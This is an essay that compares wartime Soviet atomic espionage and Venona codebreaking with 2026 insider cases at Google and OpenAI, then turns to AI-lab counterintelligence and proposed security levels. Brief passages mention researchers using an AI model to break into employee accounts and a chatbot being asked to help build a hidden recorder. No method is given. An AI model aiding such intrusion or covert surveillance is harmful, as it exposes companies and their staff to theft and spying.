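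Soviet intelligence officers in the United States reported to Moscow in enciphered cables. A clerk first used a codebook to turn each word or phrase into a group of digits. He then added digits from a one-time pad, sheets of random numbers that only he and Moscow had, and dropped any tens instead of carrying them. If the codebook gave 2415 for a word and the sheet gave 7830, he sent 9245. Moscow subtracted 7830 and looked up 2415. An eavesdropper could not tell what 9245 stood for, because any group in the codebook could produce it with the right digits on the sheet. Nobody can break this system if the clerks use each sheet only once.

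In 1942, with the German army deep in Soviet territory, the makers of the pads produced about 35,000 pages of duplicate numbers and sent the copies to widely separated users to limit the damage. Lieutenant Richard Hallock, an American Army codebreaker, still found Soviet trade messages encrypted with the same pages.

If a second clerk used the same sheet to encipher the group 6082, he would send 3812. A codebreaker who subtracts 3812 from 9245, digit by digit and without borrowing, gets 6433. Subtracting 6082 from 2415 the same way also gives 6433, so the key cancels out and the result depends only on the two messages. The codebreaker can then guess a common word in one message and check whether it makes sense of the other. He still has to work out the codebook, which Meredith Gardner and his colleagues reconstructed piece by piece.

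The method worked only where two messages shared a page. Codebreakers decrypted 49 per cent of the civilian intelligence service's cables from 1944, but only 15 per cent from 1943 and 1.5 per cent from 1945. They could therefore read a good deal about Fuchs's meetings in New York and Hall's first approach, but very little about the months in 1945 when both men handed over the design of the plutonium bomb. John Earl Haynes told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that historians also know almost nothing about the operations of the GRU, Koval's service.

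The Army began work on the Soviet cables in February 1943, but Gardner did not read a message revealing espionage against the Manhattan Project until 20 December 1946. His August 1947 memorandum on the cover names in the traffic is in the CIA collection. The names were not matched to Fuchs until 1949 or to Hall until early 1950. In the Greenglass and Rosenberg cases, the cables mainly confirmed what the FBI had learned from confessions.

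The government kept Venona classified until 1995, so prosecutors could not use it in court, according to Pruitt, a writer for the History Channel. They needed other evidence to convict anyone, which in practice meant a confession. May, Fuchs and Greenglass confessed, but Hall did not.

By 1949, secrecy about the codebreaking programme did more to keep evidence from juries than to keep information from Moscow. William Weisband, a Soviet agent who worked as a linguist alongside the codebreakers, had revealed the programme's existence in about 1945. Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who also spied for Moscow, learned of it officially in 1949. The secrecy still had some value, because the Soviet services may not have known which messages the Americans could read.

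### Testing the explanations

The wartime controls could have missed these men for several reasons, and the six cases do not all support the same one. Department of Energy historians emphasize that most of the sources were volunteers who acted for ideological reasons rather than for money. Fuchs and Hall fit this description. Volunteers also spare an intelligence service its riskiest step, which is approaching someone who may report it. Moscow gave its New York officers a list of leading American scientists to cultivate, but according to Haynes they never made successful contact with any of them.

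The GRU had trained Koval and sent him to America, so he does not fit the pattern of volunteers. Volunteering also does not by itself explain why security missed someone. Joseph Weinberg volunteered his help in Berkeley, as Hall did in New York, but the FBI had bugged the house where he made the offer.

The department's historians also point to the size of the Soviet network in the United States before the project began. In March 1939 Walter Krivitsky, a former Soviet military intelligence officer, told the State Department that the Soviet secret police had two separate branches in the country. One ran from the embassy, with centres in the consulates and at Amtorg, the trading company that Hall visited five years later. The other had its chief in New York, and Krivitsky had no doubt that its agents included many American citizens.

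Greenglass is the best example of an existing network at work, since his brother-in-law was already running one. But Haynes describes a Soviet intelligence service that Stalin's purges of the late 1930s had wrecked. By early 1941 it had one experienced officer left in the United States, and his deputy was a border guard who had come over to run security for the Soviet exhibit at the 1939 World's Fair. To rebuild quickly, Moscow dropped its old reluctance to recruit American Communists. Hall had to make some effort to find a Soviet officer. The Soviet Union's existing advantage was the number of sympathetic Americans rather than the officers who handled them.

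The alliance with Moscow affected what counterintelligence looked for. Haynes says that the FBI and the Army ranked Germany first, Japan and Italy roughly tied for second, and the Soviet Union fourth. Arthur Adams, the GRU officer in the Chicago case, remained free partly because officials worried about relations with an ally. But the FBI and the Army acted promptly against Soviet contacts at Berkeley in the middle of the war, and Fuchs went on spying in Britain for years after the alliance had collapsed. The Spectator Australia notes that Fuchs did not face the death penalty after his arrest because the Soviet Union had been an ally when he spied.

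Haste explains much of the failure to catch Koval. The Army needed technicians and accepted a family history that a few days of questions in Sioux City would have disproved. Haste explains less of the failure to catch Fuchs, because the Atomic Energy Commission cleared him in 1947, once again on a British official's word, when the war was over and there was no longer a rush to build a bomb.

The routine checks looked for Communists and for people with links to Axis countries. Hall, as a teenager, was unlikely to fail them. Fuchs should have failed on both counts, because he was a German who had spoken publicly for the Communist Party, but nobody in the District applied the criteria to him. Greenglass's case was similar, because Army counterintelligence already knew that his brother-in-law was a Communist.

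Some staff had to know how the whole bomb worked, which explains Fuchs's access at Los Alamos and, to a lesser extent, Hall's. It does not explain the access of Greenglass or Seborer, whose jobs were narrow. Koval was in between, since he had no role in design but could move around freely.

Divided responsibility is another cause, and it best explains why security missed Fuchs. MI5 had doubts about him, but the District controlled his access, and the FBI could not investigate him unless the Army asked. Haynes adds that the Army did not tell the FBI about the project at first, and that the bureau took a couple of years to work out what it was.

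### Whether anyone could have prevented it

The Department of Energy concludes that, given the size of the Soviet network and the number of sympathetic Americans, it "seems highly unlikely in retrospect" that anyone could have kept spies out of the project. Germany's failure supports this conclusion. German intelligence tried to build a large network in the United States, but the FBI quickly caught most of its agents. In October 1940 Hoover told the White House that FBI agents had for many months been running the shortwave station German spies used to report home. The District used the same fences, badges and clearance rules against both countries. The main difference was that the Soviet Union had many sympathisers among American scientists and Germany had few, although Germany also seems never to have learned enough to target the right sites.

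The conclusion is convincing for the project as a whole, because an organisation as large as the District, with heavy turnover, was almost certain to hire somebody who wanted to help Moscow. It is much less convincing for particular spies. A former teacher had reported Clarence Hiskey, the Chicago chemist, as a Communist before the project hired him. One request to London for the file behind Fuchs's clearance would have revealed MI5's doubts, although Groves might well have accepted him anyway, as he accepted Oppenheimer.

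What the Soviet Union gained depended on which spies got in. Fuchs nearly didn't go to Los Alamos, because the head of the British group had wanted to keep him on diffusion work. Without him, Moscow would still have had Hall and Greenglass, but Hall's account of implosion was less detailed, and Greenglass could not have confirmed the physics. Beria, who suspected a trap even with several sources, would have had more reason to doubt the intelligence. Hall would probably have been the hardest of the six spies to stop, because there was so little for security to find.

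### How much time the Soviet Union saved

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The Department of Energy's historians estimate that espionage brought the bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) reports a similar figure, one or two years at most, which its writer heard from Georgy Flerov, a physicist who worked on the bomb. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs's contribution alone. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article about David Holloway's history of the Soviet project, says that by the best estimates the Soviet Union would have had a bomb in 1951 or 1952 without espionage, two or three years later than it did.

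These figures are not independent, since the department cites Holloway's book for its estimate. A book review published by the CIA goes much further and calls the 1949 test "the direct result" of Soviet infiltration. That claim is hard to reconcile with how the Soviet project ran.

Before the German invasion, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile material, using a paper that Rudolf Peierls had published openly in Britain, according to David Holloway, who interviewed many of the Soviet scientists (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *David Holloway’s Interview*). Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, adds that a Leningrad institute had built the first cyclotron in Europe. Shamberg, an economist who had spent most of his career in the Soviet Union, objects to Russian books that present spies as the creators of the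 bomb. Scientists this capable could tell a good intelligence report from a bad one, and could probably have built a bomb without any reports.

Scientists had agreed to hold back their papers on fission, which kept the details from foreign readers but also signalled that the subject mattered. Flerov noticed that British and American journals had stopped printing such papers, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to warn him.

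Moscow made little use of its atomic intelligence during the war. A British report showing that a bomb was feasible arrived in the autumn of 1941, as the German army approached the capital, and nobody acted on it. Stalin approved a small research project a year later. As late as May 1945, when Fuchs and Hall were both reporting from Los Alamos, Beria and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, were asking for about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. The bombing of Hiroshima, which was public knowledge, prompted Stalin to set up a special committee on 20 August 1945 and make the bomb the country's highest priority.

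After that, the stolen design mattered a great deal. According to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, Beria received a detailed plan of the plutonium bomb in October 1945. Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose to copy the American design because they were under pressure to work quickly. Holloway thinks the most important information from Fuchs was that plutonium gives off neutrons on its own. Soviet physicists had no plutonium to measure, so they could not have learned this until their reactors were running. By then they might have spent a long time on a gun-type bomb that would not work.

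### Uranium as the limit

The Soviet Union needed both a design and enough fissile metal to build a bomb, and in August 1945 it did not know where its uranium would come from. Groves expected a Soviet bomb to take ten to twenty years, partly because he had tried to buy up the world's known uranium supplies, as Wellerstein explained in a 2013 interview for Voices of the Manhattan Project, an oral history collection. The Americans had ore from the Belgian Congo that was up to 60 or 70 per cent uranium. Soviet ore was less than 1 per cent uranium, and the state used prisoners to mine it.

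The Soviet Union also found uranium in occupied Germany. In 1945 Khariton's search party discovered about 100 tons of hidden uranium oxide there, which Kurchatov later said had saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. If so, this one find saved about as much time, at least on the reactor, as some historians credit to all the spies together. Large deposits discovered in the Soviet zone in 1946 supplied most of the early project's uranium.

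Production problems also delayed the Soviet bomb. Kurchatov had promised one in 1947, but the first production reactor had to shut down for a year, and the uranium enrichment plants delivered no highly enriched uranium until 1951. As a result, nearly four years passed between Beria receiving the detailed plan of the bomb and the test. For at least some of that time, his designers were waiting for plutonium, so receiving the plan a few months later might not have delayed the test.

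The 1951 date also suggests an upper limit on how much the implosion design helped. Once they had enough enriched uranium, Soviet engineers could have built a gun-type bomb without knowing how implosion worked. Wellerstein says that the Hiroshima bomb used about 64 kilograms, which would have taken time to accumulate. The Soviet Union could then have tested its first bomb in 1952 or a little later, which fits the later end of the range in Carnegie Quarterly. This limit is uncertain because Fuchs had also told Moscow about diffusion, and without his help enrichment might have taken even longer.

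### Stolen data as a check

Wellerstein is more sceptical than Holloway. He told Voices of the Manhattan Project that he was not certain espionage had saved the Soviet Union much time, because Beria trusted neither his spies nor his scientists. Beria set two teams to work on the same problem without telling either about the other, then called them together if their answers differed. His staff also rewrote stolen reports as the work of an unnamed Soviet laboratory and asked scientists to assess them. Only one or two people on the project knew where the material came from, and the scientists ended up redoing the American experiments.

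Used this way, the data let Kurchatov check whether a result was right, but somebody still had to do the calculation. Wellerstein also argues that most of the work of making a bomb is producing the fissile material, and that Soviet engineers had some stolen information about this but had to solve most of the problems themselves. He thinks it is very difficult to quantify how much time the espionage saved.

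Kurchatov rated the intelligence more highly, writing that it let his people "bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem". He had no obvious reason to credit the spies over his own work, and he knew better than anyone what the project had skipped. Repeating an experiment with a known result is also much quicker than designing it from scratch. He and Wellerstein could both be right if the shortcuts were mainly in the physics while the delays were in the factories.

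Haynes argues that espionage mainly saved the Soviet Union money and labour. The Americans had tried several ways of separating uranium and making plutonium, and Soviet engineers learned which ones worked without paying for the failures. But Haynes goes too far in saying that they needed only a fraction of the American manpower. Holloway cites official figures showing more than 600,000 people involved in the Soviet project in 1951, over four times the Manhattan Project's peak. About half were mining or looking for uranium, and many others were on construction sites, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest a large saving in labour. The Soviet project also didn't drop the more expensive options. According to The New York Review of Books, Kurchatov worked on both uranium-235 and plutonium, as the Americans had.

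Washington's surprise at the Soviet bomb test in 1949 is poor evidence that espionage saved the Soviet Union much time. Wellerstein says that most American scientists in 1945 expected a Soviet bomb in three to five years, and that people repeated that forecast every year until the Soviet test. The 1945 forecast was correct. The forecasters did not know about the spies, so if they judged Soviet abilities well, espionage made little difference to the date. But they may have overestimated a country that had just lost some 26 million people, in which case espionage could have mattered more.

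### What intelligence could not supply

The spies could not deliver uranium, graphite or plutonium. Flerov noted that the Soviet Union had to make its own reactors, plutonium and conventional explosives. Groves believed industrial know-how was the greater obstacle, and the year-long reactor shutdown suggests he was partly right. The documents also left many technical questions open, as Soviet scientists pointed out in the 1990s when former intelligence officers claimed the credit.

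Stolen papers also could not replace original work on the hydrogen bomb. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an American concept for the weapon, and the Soviet leadership set up two groups to study the problem. Only one group saw his material. The other included Andrei Sakharov, whose own design became the first that the Soviet Union tested, in August 1953.

Beria never got certainty from the files either. When a scientist showed him a piece of plutonium, Beria asked how he could know what it was. The scientist told him to feel its warmth, and Beria answered that somebody might have heated it. After the 1949 Soviet test, he asked a physicist who had watched the 1946 American tests whether this one had looked the same.

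## Two prosecutions, at Google and OpenAI, and how AI companies guard against spies

Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass all had valid passes to the laboratory whose secrets they gave away. Two recent criminal cases at American AI companies also concern employees. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential documents about the company's AI data centres. A jury convicted him in January 2026, although the judge later threw out half the counts. Abdulrahman Alfozan was an engineer at OpenAI until federal agents arrested him in October 2026 over a recorder hidden in a conference room. He has pleaded not guilty and, as of late November, was awaiting trial.

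### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google in May 2019 and worked on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres, where the company trains and operates large AI models. His job was to make GPUs, the chips that most AI developers use, work efficiently. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google gave access to the documents he took only to employees whose jobs related to the subject. Ding's job did, so he had access under this need-to-know rule.

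The documents fell into seven categories, which covered the design of Google's own AI chips (called TPUs), its GPU machines, the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and a custom network card. Hals explains in *La condamnation d'un ancien ingénieur de Google pour vol de secrets* that some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on the chipmaker Nvidia. None of the categories covers model weights. Like the K-25 notes in Arthur Adams's briefcase, the files described equipment that someone else would still have had to build.

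The known size of the theft grew as the case went on. In its *Indictment* (2024), the Department of Justice charged Ding with four counts of theft and alleged that he had taken more than 500 files. A year later it charged him with fourteen counts and alleged that he had taken more than 1,000 files. According to the department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the trial evidence showed that he stole more than 2,000 pages.

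Google had guards, badge readers and cameras at most building entrances. Software monitored and logged certain transfers of data out of its network. Another system compared badge scans with logins and sent the security team an "Impossible Location Signal" if an employee seemed to be in two places at once. The company also automatically limited the network access of staff travelling in China.

Ding copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors said this helped him avoid immediate detection, probably because the new files no longer looked like the originals. He uploaded files from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023.

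About three weeks after Ding started, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, emailed him about becoming its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and stock. Ding spent nearly five months in China from October 2022 and joined Rongshu's meetings with investors. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which planned to build software for managing large groups of AI chips. He didn't tell Google about either company. In November he sent Zhisuan's staff a document claiming experience with Google's platform of ten thousand chips, which they "just need to replicate and upgrade".

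Google first caught Ding over a much smaller theft, when he uploaded more files to a second personal account on 2 December 2023 while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his own work. On 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted everything, without mentioning the earlier uploads. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned.

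Around 29 December Google learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It locked his laptop, searched his past network activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. The uploads had been in Google's records all along, but the company didn't find them until 19 months after the first one.

Investigators also reviewed video from the entrance to Ding's office building, which showed another employee scanning Ding's badge on 4, 6 and 8 December, when Ding was in China. The employee said Ding had asked for this so that he would appear to be at work. The last scan was on the day Ding signed the statement about deleting the files. Google's location check was supposed to catch a badge scan in America combined with a login from China, but the indictment mentions no such alert. The badge readers could record only that someone had used the badge, so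 investigators had to watch the video to find out who.

### Ding's conviction and sentence

On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial in San Francisco, the jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage means stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. The Department of Justice called this the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

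The defence disputed both kinds of charge. One of Ding's lawyers argued that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret and that prosecutors were turning Google's employee rules into criminal law (Bloomberg Government, *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*, 2026). Another told the jury at the end of the trial that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). Prosecutors pointed to his statements to investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. They also said he meant to help two entities that the Chinese government controlled.

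Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts on 20 August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He ruled that no rational jury could have been sure that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that the Chinese government would benefit. The dates in the indictment help to explain this. Ding cited Chinese government policy in an investor presentation in November 2023. His application to a state-sponsored talent programme and a Zhisuan memo about selling to government agencies followed in about December. All three came more than six months after the charged thefts.

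The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The fine is $2,500 in Miller's (2026) *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* but $25,000 in Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. The sentencing guidelines suggested no more than six months in prison, which Chhabria thought too low for what Ding had done. The law allowed up to ten years for each count.

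Chhabria's descriptions of the theft are hard to reconcile. In August he found that the evidence showed the theft was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). At the sentencing he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property" (quoted in Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). He may have meant Ding's dealings in China in August and the year of copying at the sentencing.

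Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, including five Chinese entities, according to Hess (2026), *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. The same month, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint still described Ding as convicted of "giving the material to China". The court record does not support that. It establishes that he stole Google's secrets while pursuing business in China, but does not establish whether anyone there received the files.

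### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI's security staff found a recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port on the back of the television. According to the L.A. Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026), OpenAI's leaders held meetings and briefed government officials in the room.

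The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) identifies the device as a Seeed Studio XIAO ESP32-S3, a thumb-sized circuit board from a Chinese manufacturer, with a microphone, a camera sensor and storage on a memory card. OpenAI called it a "sophisticated recording device" with advanced encryption, designed to evade detection. The board is an ordinary part that anyone can buy, so any sophistication must have been mostly in the software.

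OpenAI said it used its own AI models to work out what the device was and where it came from, and concluded that one employee had planted it a few days earlier. It told the FBI. Most reports say agents arrested Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, on 9 October, though The National gives 8 October. OpenAI, where he had worked on the product team since July 2025, dismissed him the same day.

The conference room had no camera when the listening device was placed there. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that other cameras recorded Alfozan near the room on nearly a dozen occasions in September. Prosecutors say he was not authorized to enter the room, according to The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?*. They also allege that he planned to place more recorders around the office, and that staff found an unattended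 bag containing his wallet, ID and a second device.

Some of the alleged evidence comes from AI tools. In the criminal complaint, prosecutors allege that Alfozan asked a company tool about buildings, meeting rooms and executives' whereabouts, and that someone used a chatbot account associated with his wife to ask for help building a voice-activated recorder that would connect to Wi-Fi and encrypt its memory card. According to a later court filing, described in a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, he used an internal AI tool to find out which officials were likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. According to the same filing, a member of the Saudi royal family was in regular contact with him and was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture.

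Prosecutors argued that Alfozan was about to leave the country. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*, they said he had booked one-way flights to Saudi Arabia for himself, his wife and their baby for 12 October. They also said that the Saudi government had paid for the wife's and child's tickets, and that after that flight fell through, a member of the Saudi military booked them another. Alfozan's lawyer answered that the military man was the wife's brother-in-law and that she had left because of a visa problem.

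Senior officials described the case as a threat to national security. Attorney General Todd Blanche called it an alleged attempt "by a Saudi national to steal sensitive communications". But Alfozan faces only one count of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign state. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November.

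The judge, Alex Tse, refused to release him in October because of the risk that he would not return to court. In mid-November prosecutors told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. On 24 November Tse said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," and ordered his release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew.

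At the same hearing the prosecutor, Nick Parker, said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, including dozens of meetings at OpenAI, and trade-secret material on his computer. The trade-secret material does not necessarily contradict what his office had told the court a week earlier, since an engineer may have company secrets on his computer for work. The recordings are potentially more damaging, because a recorder that staff found two days after it was allegedly installed is unlikely to have made so many. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* gives a trial date of 20 January, which the defence wants to postpone.

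Ding took documents about Google's data centres from a laptop, and the OpenAI recorder was in an office building, so neither case involved a break-in at a data centre. In both, the employer's own security staff found the evidence, unlike the wartime cases at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, where discovery took years and came from outside. That is a good sign, but other cases may not have become public. An employee who memorised an algorithmic secret and described it over dinner would have left no upload or device to find.

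### Training, hiring and closed rooms

OpenAI trains its employees to expect approaches outside work. The Wall Street Journal describes a scenario in which a spy with a child befriends an employee at a playground and gradually asks about the job. Other training covers people who offer money, listen in cafes or use romance to get close to a target. OpenAI tells staff not to wear the company's logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has compromised the cleaners. Anthropic and Google give similar warnings.

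Such training protects employees from being tricked but does little to stop an employee who wants to help an outsider. Ding had also taken Google's training on protecting trade secrets.

The companies have hired former intelligence officers to look for such people. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports figures that Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs, a firm that tracks workforces. Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. OpenAI's hires rose from nine in 2025 to 22 in 2026, and Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. The figures include any hires who have since left, and they depend on which jobs Revelio counts as counterintelligence.

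Some of the recruits are senior. Paul Nakasone, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024, is a former director of the National Security Agency, the government's main codebreaking and electronic intelligence service. Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, became OpenAI's head of corporate security in August 2025. David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, sits on an Anthropic advisory council.

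Anthropic has also recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. This work is closer to what the District's undercover agents did than anything in the training sessions.

OpenAI has also changed its offices, adding turnstiles and closing off some areas with what the report calls "tented spaces". It separates private meeting rooms from public ones and sets different entry rules for each. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has its own building in Menlo Park, California, which is closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These restrictions still depend on people following the rules. The OpenAI conference room was off limits to Alfozan, according to prosecutors, and it had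 no camera.

The companies also screen applicants. Anthropic says it vets staff strictly and monitors for insider risk. In filings before its November 2026 IPO, it wrote that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. It also warned that governments or competitors could pressure people after they joined.

Vetting at hiring would probably not have stopped Ding, who had worked at Google for three years before his first upload. Aviv Nahum, whose firm sells software for detecting insiders, told the Wall Street Journal that companies traditionally check who a person is and then trust what they do, so they can miss a threat that develops later. Nahum has a commercial interest in this view, but Ding's case fits it.

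### Who can see the research

Limits on access matter more if some employees will turn out to be disloyal, and OpenAI's own people have criticized the company most over these limits. Five people familiar with the company told Reuters that staff began raising security concerns before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and took them to its leaders and board. Some staff thought managers cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

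The main complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared store, or monorepo. Anyone with access to the code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and Slack, a messaging service, where a determined person could find it. Three people also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, including the sandboxes where researchers test new models.

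OpenAI disputes part of this. It says that much of its most sensitive work is stored separately under strict access controls, and that the monorepo does not contain all its code, critical details of its models or the model weights. It has restricted access to sensitive work, which one of the five confirmed, and says it now reviews its internal tools regularly. Both accounts can be accurate, because most of the complaints concern past practice and broad access to code, while the reply is mainly about present practice and the weights. Neither shows how much an ordinary engineer can still learn about algorithmic secrets.

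AI tools have made broad access riskier. The monorepo's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. In July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached internal systems including the monorepo. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks. In late October another firm, Cathedral Systems, said it had broken into Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic described the exposed data as business contacts and basic account records.

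A hacker had already reached OpenAI's internal discussions in 2023 and taken details about GPT-4, the company's leading model at the time. OpenAI says the hacker saw only Slack channels open to the whole company, which suggests that any employee could read those details. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, later shared with some board members a memo provocatively titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", in which he warned that China could infiltrate the company.

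OpenAI and Anthropic have kept a fairly open research culture because it attracts staff and helps people come up with ideas, the same reasons Oppenheimer gave for open discussion at Los Alamos. Competition is another reason. Will DePue, who resigned as an OpenAI researcher in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Groves also put speed first, but his scientists at Los Alamos didn't go home to a city every night, as OpenAI's employees do.

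In August Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters's sources.

### The government's part

In July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). The Ding case gives their criticism some support. Google had already found the uploads when FBI agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight to Beijing. OpenAI also identified a suspect before it called the FBI. There is no sign in the court papers or OpenAI's statements that the government warned either employer.

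After Alfozan's arrest, FBI Director Kash Patel called protecting AI secrets one of the bureau's "highest counterintelligence priorities". Some Trump administration officials have described employing Chinese nationals at AI companies as a weakness. Ding is a Chinese national, but a rule based on nationality would hurt the companies, because China supplies much of the world's top AI talent. It also would not have kept Hall, Greenglass and Seborer out of the Manhattan Project, since all three were American.

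Officials now have less freedom to act on suspicion than the Army had when it called up Clarence Hiskey. Google and OpenAI could only dismiss or suspend an employee and call the FBI, and prosecutors then needed a charge they could prove in open court. Those charges were seven counts of theft for Ding and, so far, one count of illegal recording for Alfozan.

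## Which wartime measures would protect an AI campus

Google and OpenAI guard their research with tools open to any employer, and neither company has the powers Groves had. Some American writers want the government itself to guard the most advanced AI work, using the Manhattan Project as a model.

### Proposals for a second Manhattan Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had warned board members about Chinese infiltration, popularized the comparison between AI and the Manhattan Project in June 2024 with his essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he recalls that Leo Szilard was mocked for his early appeals for secrecy. More physicists came round as results arrived, and once most of them believed a bomb was possible, the government took over. Aschenbrenner expects scientists, executives and officials to reach a similar consensus about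 AI. Later that year, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" to build AI that could match people at most intellectual work.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) gives the most detailed plan for guarding such a project. The report, written for the firm Gladstone AI, draws on a year of interviews with more than 100 people, including former special forces soldiers, intelligence officers and AI researchers. It proposes building new data centres on undeveloped land far from cities, staffing them with contractors who have security clearances and moving the research into secure buildings. The Department of Energy would probably oversee the work. Private companies would run it day to day, much as Du Pont ran Hanford for the Army, because most of the specialists asked doubted that the government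 could.

Harris and Harris's most concrete evidence comes from a visit to an AI data centre in November 2024. A former special forces operator estimated that an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component. The site's head of security thought repairs to the $2 billion facility would take at least six months. Harris and Harris blacked out the method to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. Their claim that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company rests largely on unnamed sources and goes well beyond what the public cases prove.

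Most of these writers measure security on a scale from RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the American government. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defined five security levels by the kind of attacker that a developer's defences could probably stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the scale to algorithmic secrets, and the last column of the table gives examples of the measures it adds at each level.

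| Level | Attacker | Attacker's resources | Added protection for algorithmic secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Private test copies of internal models, intrusion detection |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Formal compartments, screening of new staff |
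| 4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence services | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Encryption between compartments, limits on travel and remote work |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Cleared staff, nobody in two top compartments, living quarters on site |

On this scale, stopping an employee who acts alone, as Linwei Ding did as far as the court record shows, requires level 3. Klaus Fuchs had both an insider's access and the support of a foreign intelligence service, so stopping him would have required level 4 or 5. The levels rest on expert judgement. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists and call their benchmarks preliminary.

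Researchers behind the 2024 report later proposed a national sprint to level 5 in an essay for the think tank IFP. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit, wants AI companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out its first draft rules in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which lists senior security officers at Anthropic and OpenAI among the contributors but notes that a listing does not imply endorsement.

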